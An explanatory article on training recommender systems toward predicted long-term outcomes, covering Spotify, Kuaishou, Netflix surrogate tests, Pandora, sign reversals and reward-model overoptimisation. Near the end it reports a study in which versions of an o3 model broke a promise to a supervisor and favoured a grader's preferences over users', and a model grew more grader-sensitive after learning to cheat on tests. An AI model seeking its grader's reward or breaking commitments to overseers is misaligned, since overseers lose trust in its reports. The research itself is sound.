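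A second test measured listening across the whole app. For nine weeks, Spotify pinned a shelf of recommended podcasts near the top of the home screen. Tens of thousands of shows were eligible, and users saw the shelf each time they opened the screen. Compared with ranking by the chance of an immediate listen, ranking by long-term value raised listening to newly discovered podcasts by 6.2% over the first six weeks. The number of users with at least one lasting discovery rose by 5.4%. A discovery counted as lasting if the user came back to the podcast on at least three separate days, for two hours of listening in total.

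Total podcast listening in week 8 was 1.7% higher, so the new listening can't simply have replaced other podcasts. Some of it may have replaced music, which the measure doesn't cover. The effect took many weeks to build, so a short test would have understated it.

### Where the 120,000-fold saving comes from

Spotify could have avoided most of these assumptions by randomising recommendations and comparing people's total listening two months later, but total listening varies so much between people that the experiment would have to be very large. Suppose total podcast listening over 60 days has a standard deviation of 1,000 minutes, and one recommendation adds 2 minutes more than another. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would require about 2 million people per recommendation. Listening to the recommended show alone might have a standard deviation of only 30 minutes, in which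 case 1,800 people per recommendation would be enough.

Maystre and colleagues measured the actual difference by reusing data from the banner test. They treated the two policies as two actions and estimated the value of each in three ways: average total podcast minutes, average minutes with the recommended show, and the share of people who listened multiplied by the average later listening of 7,000 people who had discovered a show the same way. Even with 2.56 million recommendations, they couldn't distinguish the two policies by total minutes. The standard error of that estimate was more than 350 times that of the third. Because the data needed for a given precision grow with the square of the standard error, and 350² is 122,500, using total minutes would require an estimated 120,000 times as much data.

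Most of the saving comes from ignoring what people do with other shows. The rest comes from using past discoveries to estimate what a first listen is worth, which helps most with niche shows that the app rarely recommends. However, the three methods estimate the same quantity only if the assumptions hold. If a recommendation makes someone listen less to other podcasts, measuring total minutes would eventually show the loss, but the efficient method would never detect it. So Spotify still needs occasional tests on the scale of the shelf experiment, even if it never trains the model on total listening.

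### Learning from the time until people return

Some companies train recommenders directly on return visits. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Song and colleagues, 2019) describes an early design from the shopping company JD.com that combined clicks, browsing depth and a bonus for coming back soon. The bonus was a constant divided by the time between visits, so returning after one day earned twice as much as returning after two.

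Zou and colleagues also explain why learning long-term values from logs is unstable. The method combines a neural network, temporal-difference updates and data from an older policy that made different choices. This combination, known as the deadly triad, can make errors compound until the estimates diverge. JD.com addressed this by adding a second network that simulated users to give the first one extra training.

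Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, later put a system of this kind into full use. The system, RLUR, is described by Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*. Whenever a user requests more videos, existing models score every candidate for eight kinds of response, such as watch time, likes and comments. RLUR sets a weight between 0 and 4 for each score, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted totals. Because RLUR sets only eight numbers, it avoids the enormous number of possible actions that Wang and colleagues at Pinterest list among the obstacles to using reinforcement learning in production.

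RLUR tries to minimise the discounted sum of return times,

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …,

where each T is the time from the last request of one session to the first request of the next, and γ is 0.95. There is no discounting within a session. If there were, a return time that followed a session of 50 requests would count for only about 8% at the first request, and RLUR would learn little about how to start a session.

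The same return time means different things for different people. Six hours is a long absence for someone who opens the app every hour and a short one for a weekly visitor. RLUR therefore divides each return time by a benchmark for the user and session,

benchmark = P(return takes longer than T*) × T*,

where T* is the 60th percentile of all return times and a separate model predicts the probability. This is a lower bound on the expected return time, because everyone who takes longer than T* takes at least T*. Suppose T* is 10 hours. A frequent user with a 20% chance of staying away longer has a benchmark of 2 hours, and an occasional user with an 80% chance has one of 8. If they return after 3 and 12 hours, both ratios are 1.5, so the system treats the two delays as equally bad.

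RLUR caps the ratio at 3, which limits the influence of extreme values. The cap also limits what the system can learn about long absences, because the penalty for the frequent user is the same after six hours away as after a month.

Dividing by the benchmark reduces noise from circumstances the recommender can't control. Cai and colleagues address bias by training separate policies for highly active and less active users, because the highly active group would otherwise dominate the learning. They handle the delay by adding faster rewards for watch time and interactions, and a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. They also give less weight to old data where the new policy would behave very differently from the policy that produced it.

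The faster rewards aren't potential-based. A separate value model estimates them, and RLUR's policy maximises their sum while minimising return times, with equal weight on each. The policy can therefore favour recommendations that increase watch time today but delay the user's return. Cai and colleagues justify these rewards by noting that immediate feedback and early returns are correlated, but a confounder such as free time could explain the correlation.

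In a simulator built from Kuaishou data, RLUR achieved next-day retention of 61.8%, compared with 58.7% for the cross-entropy method, a standard way of tuning the ranking weights. A simple version of RLUR that learned only from return times reached 60.1%, so the corrections for noise, bias and delay provided more than half of the improvement.

The live test compared RLUR with the same baseline for more than 100 days. By the end, people opened the app 0.450% more often, and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher. Next-day retention rose by 0.053% and seven-day retention by 0.063%. Cai and colleagues say that a change of 0.01% in retention is statistically significant on platforms of this size. The gains grew slowly for 80 days and then sharply until day 100, and the paper doesn't explain why. The simulator had predicted a relative improvement in next-day retention of about 5%, roughly a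 hundred times the live result.

### Relationships between users and authors

When a person returns, it isn't clear which video in the last session brought them back. A later Kuaishou system uses each user's relationship with each author, much as Spotify uses a listener's relationship with a show. In *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) estimate the future value of every user-author pair and use it to raise or lower the author's videos in the ranking.

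Temporal-difference learning requires the state that follows each interaction, but a user may not see the same author again for weeks. Kuaishou also can't store the full history of every user-author pair. When engineers tried to link consecutive interactions from the logs, they succeeded only 47% of the time. The first interaction between a user and an author could not be used for training until a second one occurred.

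Li and colleagues therefore train another network to predict the next state. The system can then learn from every interaction immediately, but its values rest on one more prediction. The paper gives a limit on the resulting error:

error in the value ≤ Lε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest error in the predicted state, and L measures how sharply the reward can change with the state. The multiplier 1/(1 − γ)² is 100 at γ = 0.9, which worked best in simulation, and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. In the worst case, an error in the predicted state can therefore matter much more when the system looks further ahead.

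Rare events are a second difficulty. Users click in about 3% of cases, watch for a meaningful time in 1%, follow the author in 0.2% and send a paid virtual gift in 0.01%. A model trained on gifts alone would have very few positive examples. The system learns separate values for all four actions through a shared network, so the common actions help it learn useful information about the relationship before any gift occurs.

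On Kuaishou's short-video feed, Li and colleagues tested the watch-time value on 20% of users in November and December 2024. Average watch time rose by 0.131%, daily time in the app by 0.083% and weekly retention by 0.021%. On the live-stream feed of the sister app Kwai, they used the follow and gift values, and revenue rose by 38.64%, with a 95% confidence interval from 13.43% to 60.31%. With a version without the predicted states, revenue rose by 15.21%. The two confidence intervals overlap, so the predictor's contribution is uncertain.

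### Why the effects differ so much in size

These systems report improvements that range from 81% to 0.021%, but the figures measure very different things.

| System | What the company measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Spotify banner | Minutes with the recommended show, affected users only | +81% |
| Spotify shelf | Minutes with newly discovered podcasts | +6.2% |
| Spotify shelf | All podcast minutes in week 8 | +1.7% |
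| RLUR | App opens | +0.450% |
| RLUR | Next-day retention | +0.053% |
| User-author model | Weekly retention | +0.021% |

A large effect on one show is small relative to a person's total podcast listening. Suppose an affected user listens to 1,000 minutes of podcasts in 60 days, and 5 of them go to the show on the banner. An 81% increase adds about 4 minutes, or 0.4% of the total. If half of those minutes would otherwise have gone to another podcast, the net gain is 0.2%. Including the 37% of users whose recommendation didn't change lowers the average gain to about 0.13%. The shelf had a larger effect on total listening because people saw it for nine weeks instead of receiving a single recommendation.

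Retention moves even less, because a change in ranking has little effect on whether most people return. Of 1,000 weekly users, perhaps 800 will come back whatever they see, and 190 will leave in any case. If half of the remaining 10 return under the old system, 805 people come back. If one more returns under a new system, the change has affected a tenth of the people it could influence, but retention has risen only from 805 to 806, or about 0.12%.

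Measures of rare behaviour can change much more. Only about one interaction in 10,000 leads to a gift, so a modest number of generous viewers can raise revenue by a large percentage. This also helps to explain the wide confidence interval. Pinterest's system for encouraging people to revisit saved pins had an effect of intermediate size. *Save, Revisit, Retain* reports that clicks on previously saved pins rose by 0.95% to 1.42% in a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group. These clicks are a narrow part of what people do on Pinterest, and the system trained on them directly.

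Small percentages can still represent many people. With 500 million users, a 0.021% gain in retention is 105,000 people. Li and colleagues overstate the effect when they describe a 0.02% gain at Kuaishou's scale as millions of additional active users, because at 0.021% even one million would require a platform with more than 4.7 billion users.

Effects this small are also very hard to measure. If 80% of users return each week, detecting a relative gain of 0.021% at two standard errors takes about 45 million users in each group, unless the company reduces the noise by measuring people over many weeks or adjusting for their past behaviour. Few companies have that many users. Most can test whether a recommender builds habits with particular shows or authors, but not whether it makes people slightly more or less likely to stay.

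## Checking the predictions against long experiments

A company can check its predictor by letting some experiments run until the long-term outcome arrives. Suppose the podcast app's team is testing 20 new features. After two weeks, it records each feature's forecast effect on active days in six months and whether it would launch the feature based on that forecast. It then keeps the experiments running for six months, measures the actual effects and checks whether they would have led to the same launch decisions.

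Matching decisions is easier than matching numbers, since an inflated forecast can still lead to the right launch. Precision and recall measure how well the decisions match. Precision is the share of features qualifying for launch based on the forecast that also qualify based on the long test. Recall is the share of features qualifying based on the long test that also qualify based on the forecast. If 8 of the 20 features qualify based on the long tests, and 6 qualify based on the forecast, including 5 of those 8, precision is 5/6, or 83%, and recall is 5/8, or 63%.

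Long tests withhold a better version from some users, and engineers have to maintain the old version alongside the new one. Sigerson and colleagues nevertheless count at least seven platforms that run some tests of single features for three months or more.

### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked forecasts for 200 Netflix tests of personalisation algorithms. The tests had 1,098 arms, each a group of members who received a particular version. The team predicted a member's average daily outcome over 63 days from the same outcome on each of the first 14:

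predicted average = β₀ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + … + β₁₄Y₁₄,

where Y₁ is the outcome on day 1, and so on. This is an autosurrogate with a separate weight for each day. The team learned the weights either from the same members before the test or from another test in the same part of the product, and the two approaches gave very similar forecasts.

The forecast and the two-month measurement gave the same statistical result (better, worse or no clear difference) in about 95% of arms. Precision was 79% and recall was 65%. Netflix would never have launched a version that was significantly harmful after two months by relying on the forecast.

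The 95% agreement is less impressive given that about 79% of arms showed no clear difference after two months, so giving that verdict every time would have been right 79% of the time. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The forecast classified 86.5% of arms as showing no clear difference, while the two-month measurement classified 79% that way. The two must therefore have disagreed on at least 7.5% of arms, so they can have agreed on at most 92.5%.

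Precision and recall are more informative. For every 100 versions that would have been launched based on the two-month test, the forecast identifies 65 and also selects about 17 others whose two-month effect was unclear. Zhang and colleagues at Netflix calculate that running about 53% more tests would make up for the 35 missed versions, and that shortening tests from two months to two weeks could raise testing capacity by up to 300%. The calculation assumes that the extra ideas are as good as the existing ones and that their benefits add up.

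The comparison also favours the forecast somewhat, because the 63-day average includes the 14 days used to predict it. More than a fifth of the outcome is therefore already known, and any chance difference between the groups in those two weeks affects both the forecast and the measured average.

Counting matching decisions gives a missed small gain the same weight as a missed large one. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) compared launch rules by their total return. For 123 past Netflix tests, they estimated how much the main metric would have gained if the company had followed each rule. A rule that launches one version with a gain of 0.4% beats a rule that launches three with effects of +0.3%, +0.1% and −0.1%, which total 0.3%. Cross-validation, which chooses versions on one part of the data and scores them on another, keeps lucky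 results from inflating the total. Netflix adopted a new proxy metric after this comparison and had computed it for 257 tests by the time the paper appeared.

### Simple forecasts and changing effects

Experts at a workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues broadly agreed that an autosurrogate is hard to beat. Netflix's results support this view, since a forecast that already leads to nearly the same decisions leaves little for a more elaborate index to improve. The experts also preferred simple indices because managers want to know why a forecast moved. When an index has hundreds of inputs, a team often can't explain the change, and managers stop trusting the index.

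They named some exceptions. Monthly active users has no obvious equivalent in a two-week test. Early revenue can mislead if it is gained in ways that reduce engagement, and an entirely new product may not behave like the old one.

The experts mostly judged a surrogate by whether it got the sign and statistical significance of an effect right, but the size of an effect can change a lot without changing either. When Pinterest tested badges, the effect on daily active users shrank from 7% to 2.5%. When YouTube made its home page recommendations more varied, the gain in daily viewers kept growing for more than four months. Because one effect shrank and the other grew, no single factor for converting short-term effects into long-term ones can be right for both.

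Effects on daily active users are especially slow to develop. According to the workshop, a ranking change on social media takes around a month to reach half of its final effect. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a one-week test shows about 15% of it and a two-week test about 28%.

The experts disagreed about novelty effects, which make the first days of a test unusual. One platform discards those days, while other participants thought novelty seldom changes a decision. At least one also believed a broad index could cover several kinds of change, but most of the others doubted this.

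They accepted that managers should adjust a forecast when they know a new feature differs from earlier ones. That seems sensible, but if the team records only its adjusted decisions, it can't tell whether a mistake came from the index or the manager.

### Pandora's 21-month test

Between June 2014 and April 2016, the internet radio service Pandora varied how many ads its listeners heard. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses the results for almost 35 million people. Nine groups were due to hear three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads in each break. Advertisers didn't fill every slot and the test covered only the mobile app, so the groups' actual averages ranged from 2.7 to 5.0 ads an hour.

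In the final month, each additional ad per hour reduced listening by 2.1% and active days by 1.9%. Most of the lost listening came from people using Pandora on fewer days or not at all.

These effects kept growing for 12 to 15 months. A test of a month or two would have shown the right direction but only about a third of the final effect. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2024) found a similar delay in a later Pandora test with more than seven million users over 18 months. Listening took over a year to stabilise, but subscriptions took less than six months, so even within one product the right length for a test depends on the outcome being measured.

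Goli and colleagues also asked what Pandora would have concluded without an experiment. They used several standard methods to estimate the effect of one more ad per hour from data on the 18 million listeners in the control group, who heard more or fewer ads depending on demand from advertisers.

| Method | Listening hours | Active days |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | −2.1% | −1.9% |
| Logs, simple comparison | −3.5% | −1.1% |
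| Logs, adjusted for age, postcode and earlier activity | −6.3% | −4.2% |
| Logs, using demand for different ages and regions | −11.5% | −8.9% |

The more sophisticated methods did worse. One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often the same person hears an ad. Someone who listens all day runs through the available ads and then hears fewer per hour. Long listening therefore reduces the number of ads per hour, but in the logs it looks as if fewer ads cause longer listening. Following the same people over 20 months gave almost the right answer for active days but still overstated the effect on hours listened by a factor of about three.

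Pandora sold an ad-free version for $4.99 a month, and in the experiment each extra ad per hour raised the share of subscribers by 0.14 percentage points. Estimates from the logs wrongly showed that more ads reduced subscriptions. An analyst could easily have believed this, since people who dislike the free version might never form the habit that leads them to pay.

Goli and colleagues estimated the effect of ads on listening directly, so their study doesn't test a surrogate index. But fitting an index to logs also requires separating cause from correlation, and several careful attempts to do so at Pandora failed.

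### Discounts at the Boston Globe

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* is closer to training on predictions, because it compares a policy trained on predicted outcomes with one trained on actual outcomes. The Boston Globe wanted to offer discounts to its digital subscribers. A discount loses money on people who would have stayed at full price, so the policy has to target subscribers whose decision the discount would change. In August 2018, the newspaper lowered the price for 806 of about 45,000 subscribers from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks.

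The researchers predicted each subscriber's 18-month revenue from six months of payments and reading, and trained a policy on the predictions. Once the 18 months had passed, they trained a second policy on the actual revenue. The two policies made the same choice for 72% of subscribers. The one trained on predictions earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber, with a 95% confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more.

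A policy can do well with inaccurate predictions as long as they get the sign right for each kind of subscriber. If a discount really adds $20 and the prediction is $50, the subscriber gets the discount and the newspaper loses nothing by the error. If the discount really costs $10 and the prediction is a gain of $5, the newspaper loses $10. In general,

average loss = share of subscribers who get the wrong offer × average loss on each of them.

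The policies disagreed on 28% of subscribers. If the policy trained on predictions were wrong in all of those cases, a loss of $8 per subscriber, averaged over all subscribers, would mean a loss of about $29 for each subscriber on whom they disagreed.

The study had little power to tell the policies apart. The researchers evaluated them on a fifth of the subscribers, which would include only about 160 people who had received the discount. Subscribers on whom the policies agreed provided no information about the difference. A loss of $24 is therefore still possible, which is large compared with the $40 per subscriber that the surrogate index predicted the policy would gain over three years. The paper's headline figure of $4–5 million in extra revenue from this experiment and a later one relies on the index's three-year predictions, so it can't be used to check them.

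### When the sign reverses

A sign reversal is worse than an error in size, because it leads to the wrong decision. Most workshop participants did not consider reversals a common problem and thought publications exaggerate them because they make interesting stories. Sigerson and colleagues cite researchers at Microsoft who could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

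The best-known exceptions involve the quality of what a platform shows.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Time spent falls | Time spent is higher after a year |
| Facebook removes filters against clickbait and similar content | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Activity is lower after two years |
| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time is higher after three months |
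| Bing makes its search results worse | Sessions per user rise for three days | Active days are down 0.335% over 47 days |

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes the Facebook filter and YouTube cases. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed ranked with fewer of the terms that demote poor content. Removing the terms for clickbait and "adsfarm" content had the largest effect. The users saw more posts at first but were less active two years later, though the paper doesn't report by how much. YouTube's demotion reduced watch time for several weeks before its benefits appeared.

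Sigerson and colleagues give the direction and timing of the effects in the Facebook notifications test, but not their sizes. Results from Instagram also suggest that sending fewer notifications need not reduce use. Meta (2022) described a model that targets notifications likely to change what a user does. It sent substantially fewer notifications than a model based on click-through rates, and engagement did not decline. *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (Meta, 2025) reports that a system for choosing more varied notifications also reduced their number and raised engagement. Neither result is a sign reversal. However, people may click on a notification from an app they were about to open anyway, so a click does not establish that the notification changed what they did.

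The Bing experiment shows most clearly how behaviour changes from day to day. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes a 47-day experiment in early 2011 that gave half of 2.2 million users an old, inferior ranking algorithm. On the first day, those users made 3.66 different queries per session, compared with 3.57 in the control group. They searched more because they weren't finding what they wanted, so a team that counted queries as engagement would have preferred the worse algorithm.

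Sessions per user also rose for three days and then declined, but the difference didn't reach statistical significance until almost two weeks into the test, when it was negative. The early rise was never significant, so the Bing case doesn't contradict the Microsoft researchers' finding.

The effect was much larger for people who received clearly bad results. Song and colleagues followed about 5,000 users in each group who first made one of the most damaged queries after the third week. With the old algorithm, sessions per user fell by about 5% in the first few days and by up to 20% later. These users also began to use Bing for easier tasks. The share of their searches that led to a known website rose from around 40% to as much as 64%.

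Song and colleagues then tried to predict whether a person would have more or fewer sessions the following week. Predictions from past session counts alone were no better than chance. A model that also used signs of success and effort, such as clicks and queries without a click, was right 72% of the time. This suggests that teams should watch other signals when a change affects quality. It doesn't refute the case for autosurrogates, because predicting changes in one person's use is a different task from predicting the average effect of a new version.

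Reversals also occur outside content ranking. The workshop participants mentioned games that push players hard to spend, which raises revenue at first but drives players away. They also mentioned pricing tests at Airbnb, where people book stays anywhere from days to months ahead, so a short test can cover only part of the period in which a price affects bookings.

### What the reversals have in common

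In the four platform cases, people responded to each item immediately but took longer to learn what to expect from the product. For example, a person may click on a clickbait headline the first time they see one, but after enough disappointments they stop trusting such headlines or open the app less.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the podcast app starts to favour shows with sensational titles. Listening rises immediately by 0.5%. The loss of trust will eventually cost 1.5%, and half of that loss arrives every six months, then half of the remainder, and so on. After t months,

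effect = 0.5 − 1.5 × (1 − 0.5^(t/6)).

The effect is +0.42% after two weeks and still +0.06% after three months. It turns negative after about three and a half months and reaches −0.91% after two years.

This pattern also explains why the effect of extra ads on Pandora listening grew without reversing. The ads bring no early increase in listening that could hide the later loss.

The companies often had a signal from the start that agreed with the long-term result. Facebook and YouTube had models that recognised poor content, and at Bing the share of successful queries fell as soon as the results got worse. A team that expects a change to affect quality can include such a signal in its index. Many of the platform experts whom Cunningham and colleagues consulted had found that content with higher predicted engagement often scores lower on quality, and they generally believed that ranking for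 quality improves retention. The published successes probably make this approach look better than it is, since a company has less reason to describe a demotion that permanently reduced watch time.

### How much the checks can support

Netflix's two-month window is too short to rule out most of these reversals. It would have covered the change at Bing, but YouTube's effect turned positive somewhere between three weeks and three months, and the Facebook effects may have taken much longer.

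Finding no harmful launches is limited evidence that they are rare, even within two months. Netflix's forecasts were significant in about 148 of the 1,098 arms, and some of those were negative, so fewer than 148 would have led to a launch. If the arms were independent, zero harmful cases in 148 would still be compatible with a true rate of about 2%. At that rate, a company that launches 1,000 changes a year would launch about 20 harmful ones.

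Companies also choose which tests to continue, and that choice can hide reversals. Under an ordinary launch rule, YouTube would have dropped its demotion after three weeks and never learned that watch time recovered. When a change looks good early, the company launches it to everyone, and without a holdout it can't separate a later decline from everything else that happened that year. So reversals may be more common than companies realise, even if they are overrepresented in publications. Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence on how effects develop is scarce.

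Short tests also include too many frequent users. Someone who opens the app once a month may not appear in a two-week test, although the change will eventually reach them.

Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves or from researchers who depend on their data. Pandora let Goli and colleagues publish their results on condition that they did not discuss the policy implications for the company. Boston Globe Media helped fund the study of its discounts. The one-month figure for Facebook's filters comes from an internal document, and the two-year result comes from a book published in 2023. These ties don't make the numbers wrong, but companies can decide which successes and failures the public hears about.

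The most important limit for a team that wants to train on predictions is that these checks mostly cover choices between a few versions. Netflix's tests had an average of five or six arms, and people had designed the algorithms in them. A trained recommender chooses among thousands of shows for every listener, and training pushes it toward whatever raises the prediction most. Its choices can differ from anything in the past tests, so a predictor that did well on those tests may still be unsafe to train on. The team also has to run long tests of the trained policy itself, as Spotify did with its banner recommendations.

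## How optimising a prediction makes it fail

An accurate predictor can fail in several ways once training leads the policy to make choices that are absent from past data, and each type of failure has its own warning sign.

### A better signal and a worse outcome

Suppose each extra visit this week causes 0.2 extra active days over the next six months. The podcast app learns to send reminders, and each listener who gets them makes one more visit. The reminders also annoy these listeners, which reduces their active days by 0.5.

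forecast = 1 × 0.2 = +0.2 days

truth = 1 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 days

The value of a visit is correct here, unlike in the earlier example, where free time inflated it fourfold. The forecast fails because the annoyance affects the outcome other than through visits. This is an example of the surrogate paradox, which *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) formally defines as a treatment lowering the outcome even though it raises the surrogate on average and the surrogate raises the outcome on average.

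The best-known case is a heart drug described in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*. The drug reduced ventricular arrhythmias, a kind of abnormal heart rhythm. People with more arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart disease, so the drug won approval. Later trials found that it significantly increased cardiac deaths.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed for spotting a misleading surrogate. Two are about direct harm and confounding, which the surrogacy condition already rules out. The other is whether the treatment might change the surrogate in people other than those whose outcome depends on it.

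The forecast can be positive when the true effect is negative. Suppose half the listeners are regulars, whose future listening doesn't depend on this week's visits. The other half listen occasionally, and each visit they make adds 0.4 future listening days. A redesign leads each regular to make two more visits and each occasional listener to make one fewer. Visits rise by 0.5 per listener on average, and a visit adds 0.2 days on average, so the forecast is a gain of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 days per listener. The true effect is zero for regulars and a loss of 0.4 days for occasional listeners, which is an average loss of 0.2 days.

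*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. People with more of the surrogate must tend to have better outcomes. The treatment must not make high values of the surrogate less common. Among people with the same surrogate value, the treated must do at least as well as the untreated. The reminders break the last condition, since a listener who made three visits after a reminder has fewer active days ahead than one who made three visits without one. A team can check that condition only with long-term outcomes from people who received reminders.

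The same-day reward that misled Thumbtack seems to have been a case of the paradox, but the evidence came from only five messages. Lee and colleagues therefore recreated the paradox in a simulation where they knew the right answer. The early signal correlated with the outcome at 0.77 across users but at −1 across options. A policy that maximised the signal chose the worst option and did 50% worse than random choice.

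The same failure occurred on public data about forest types. The reward was a classifier's confidence, and rare classes were given more weight in training, which is a routine adjustment. At a moderate weight, the resulting policy was already 27% less accurate than the best fixed choice, but the correlation was still 0.32 across individual cases and about 0.2 across options. The correlation across options turned negative only at heavier weights. It gave a better warning than the correlation across cases, but the warning came late, so a weakly positive correlation across options is not much reassurance.

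Thumbtack later tested a new reward that had passed the checks. The overall business result didn't change, which Lee and colleagues attribute to messages being too similar for the users who produce most conversions. They haven't randomised users between the old reward and the new one, so nobody knows how much harm the backward reward did.

### Moving the measurement

A policy can also raise a signal without helping or harming anyone much. Sigerson and colleagues call this metric gaming and give the example of a team that notifies everyone every seven days.

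Suppose that in past experiments, each extra percentage point of users active on day 7 came with an extra 0.4 points on day 60. Weekly notifications starting on day 7 raise that day's activity from 30% to 45%, so the forecast for day 60 is a gain of 6 points. But day 60 falls between the notifications on days 56 and 63, so if people respond only on the day they get one, activity on day 60 doesn't change.

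The old relationship was real, because earlier changes had raised day-7 activity by making the app more useful, which also increased the number of users on day 60. The notifications raise day-7 activity without making the app more useful. If a policy controls the timing of notifications and is rewarded for visits on day 7, it will learn to use notifications this way through ordinary training, even if nobody planned it.

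When a system games a rewarded signal, that signal usually stops moving with closely related ones. Here, activity jumps on day 7 but stays flat on days 6 and 8. A team can keep a few related signals out of the reward and watch whether they still move with the rewarded one. This check stops working once the team uses those signals to choose between policies.

### Pushing a learned reward too far

The reminders and notifications each exploit one gap that a person could have identified in advance. A learned reward has many small errors that nobody has listed, and stronger optimisation exploits more of them. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the predicted reward keeps rising but the true reward falls.

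Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones while tracking the gold score. The score predicted by the smaller models kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

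One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. They measured how far this moves the system from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical policies and equals ln n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd),

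where α and β depend on the reward model. Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 as an illustration. Choosing the best of 10 answers gives a gold score of 0.83. The score peaks at 1.0 with about 150 answers and is down to 0.66 with 60,000.

Gao and colleagues point out that simple noise in the prediction would never make the gold score fall. If a prediction equals the true value plus noise of the same variance, an answer that scores 4 points above average is really about 2 points better than average. The prediction overstates the gain, but choosing a higher-scoring answer still tends to give a better one. For the gold score to fall, some errors must be larger, or of a different kind, among the answers the search chooses.

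The decline isn't inevitable either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a predictor that overrates every option by the same amount. Optimising it does no harm because it still ranks the options correctly. For a podcast recommender, an error of two days on every show is much less dangerous than an error that affects only shows with automatic play.

More data allows more optimisation, but the allowance grows very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the true gain that is roughly proportional to

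√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted divergence from the old policy. K should therefore grow with ln M. For best-of-n, K is close to ln n − 1, so ten times as much data justifies searching about ten times as many answers, which adds only 2.3 to K.

They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score closely followed the square root of ln M. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and slightly better in some tests with noisy preferences. The slow growth is therefore well established, but the exact formula is less certain. The labels came from a model, and the researchers chose or reweighted finished answers instead of training the language model further.

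A capable language model may learn something more general than a list of the reward model's errors, namely how to work out what its grader (the process that scores its answers) rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that had no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented memos, articles and other documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped the two.

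Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a coding task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it had seen any documents, so most of the difference came from it breaking the promise less often after learning that the grader rewards honesty.

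In a broader test on coding style, the late version also followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers more than the early version did. The increase was clear on some coding tasks and uncertain on others. The two versions differed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. Højmark and colleagues also found that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b became more than twice as sensitive to the grader's preferences after training that taught it to cheat on tests.

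None of these models were trained on predicted long-term outcomes. If an assistant were, the outcome predictor would be its grader, and the assistant might learn to produce whatever it thinks the predictor rates highly. Such an assistant would also do well on any test whose scoring it could guess. Researchers could detect the problem by changing only what the assistant believes about the scoring and checking whether its behaviour changes.

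For most systems, a simpler sign of overoptimisation is that the gap between forecast and outcome widens as training goes on. A team can check for this by releasing policies from several stages of training to small random groups and waiting to measure the outcomes. If the forecast rises from one stage to the next while the measured outcome stalls or falls, training has gone too far.

### When the system produces its own training data

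Deployed recommenders keep learning from behaviour they influence, so they collect little evidence about shows that the predictor underrates. The predictor's accuracy on everyday traffic can look high even so, because that traffic comes mostly from shows it rates highly. A drop in accuracy on randomly chosen recommendations would expose the error. In a later test, Thumbtack chose 10% of its messages at random, which provides this kind of data but also means sending some poor messages.

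A campaign on a large Chinese short-video platform shows how such a loop can amplify a small change beyond what anyone intended. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed an experiment from spring 2022. The platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random 10% of users, it raised the ranking of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed, which typically contains about 400 videos a day.

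In a sample of 200,000 users, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group during the campaign, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the campaign ended, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues argue that the old policy had been showing some people too few celebrity videos to learn how much those people liked them. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender changed what it showed afterwards. Related categories such as games, anime and sport gained a larger share of the feeds and kept it, which supports this account. Viewing of live-streams, which the campaign's ranking change didn't affect, didn't change.

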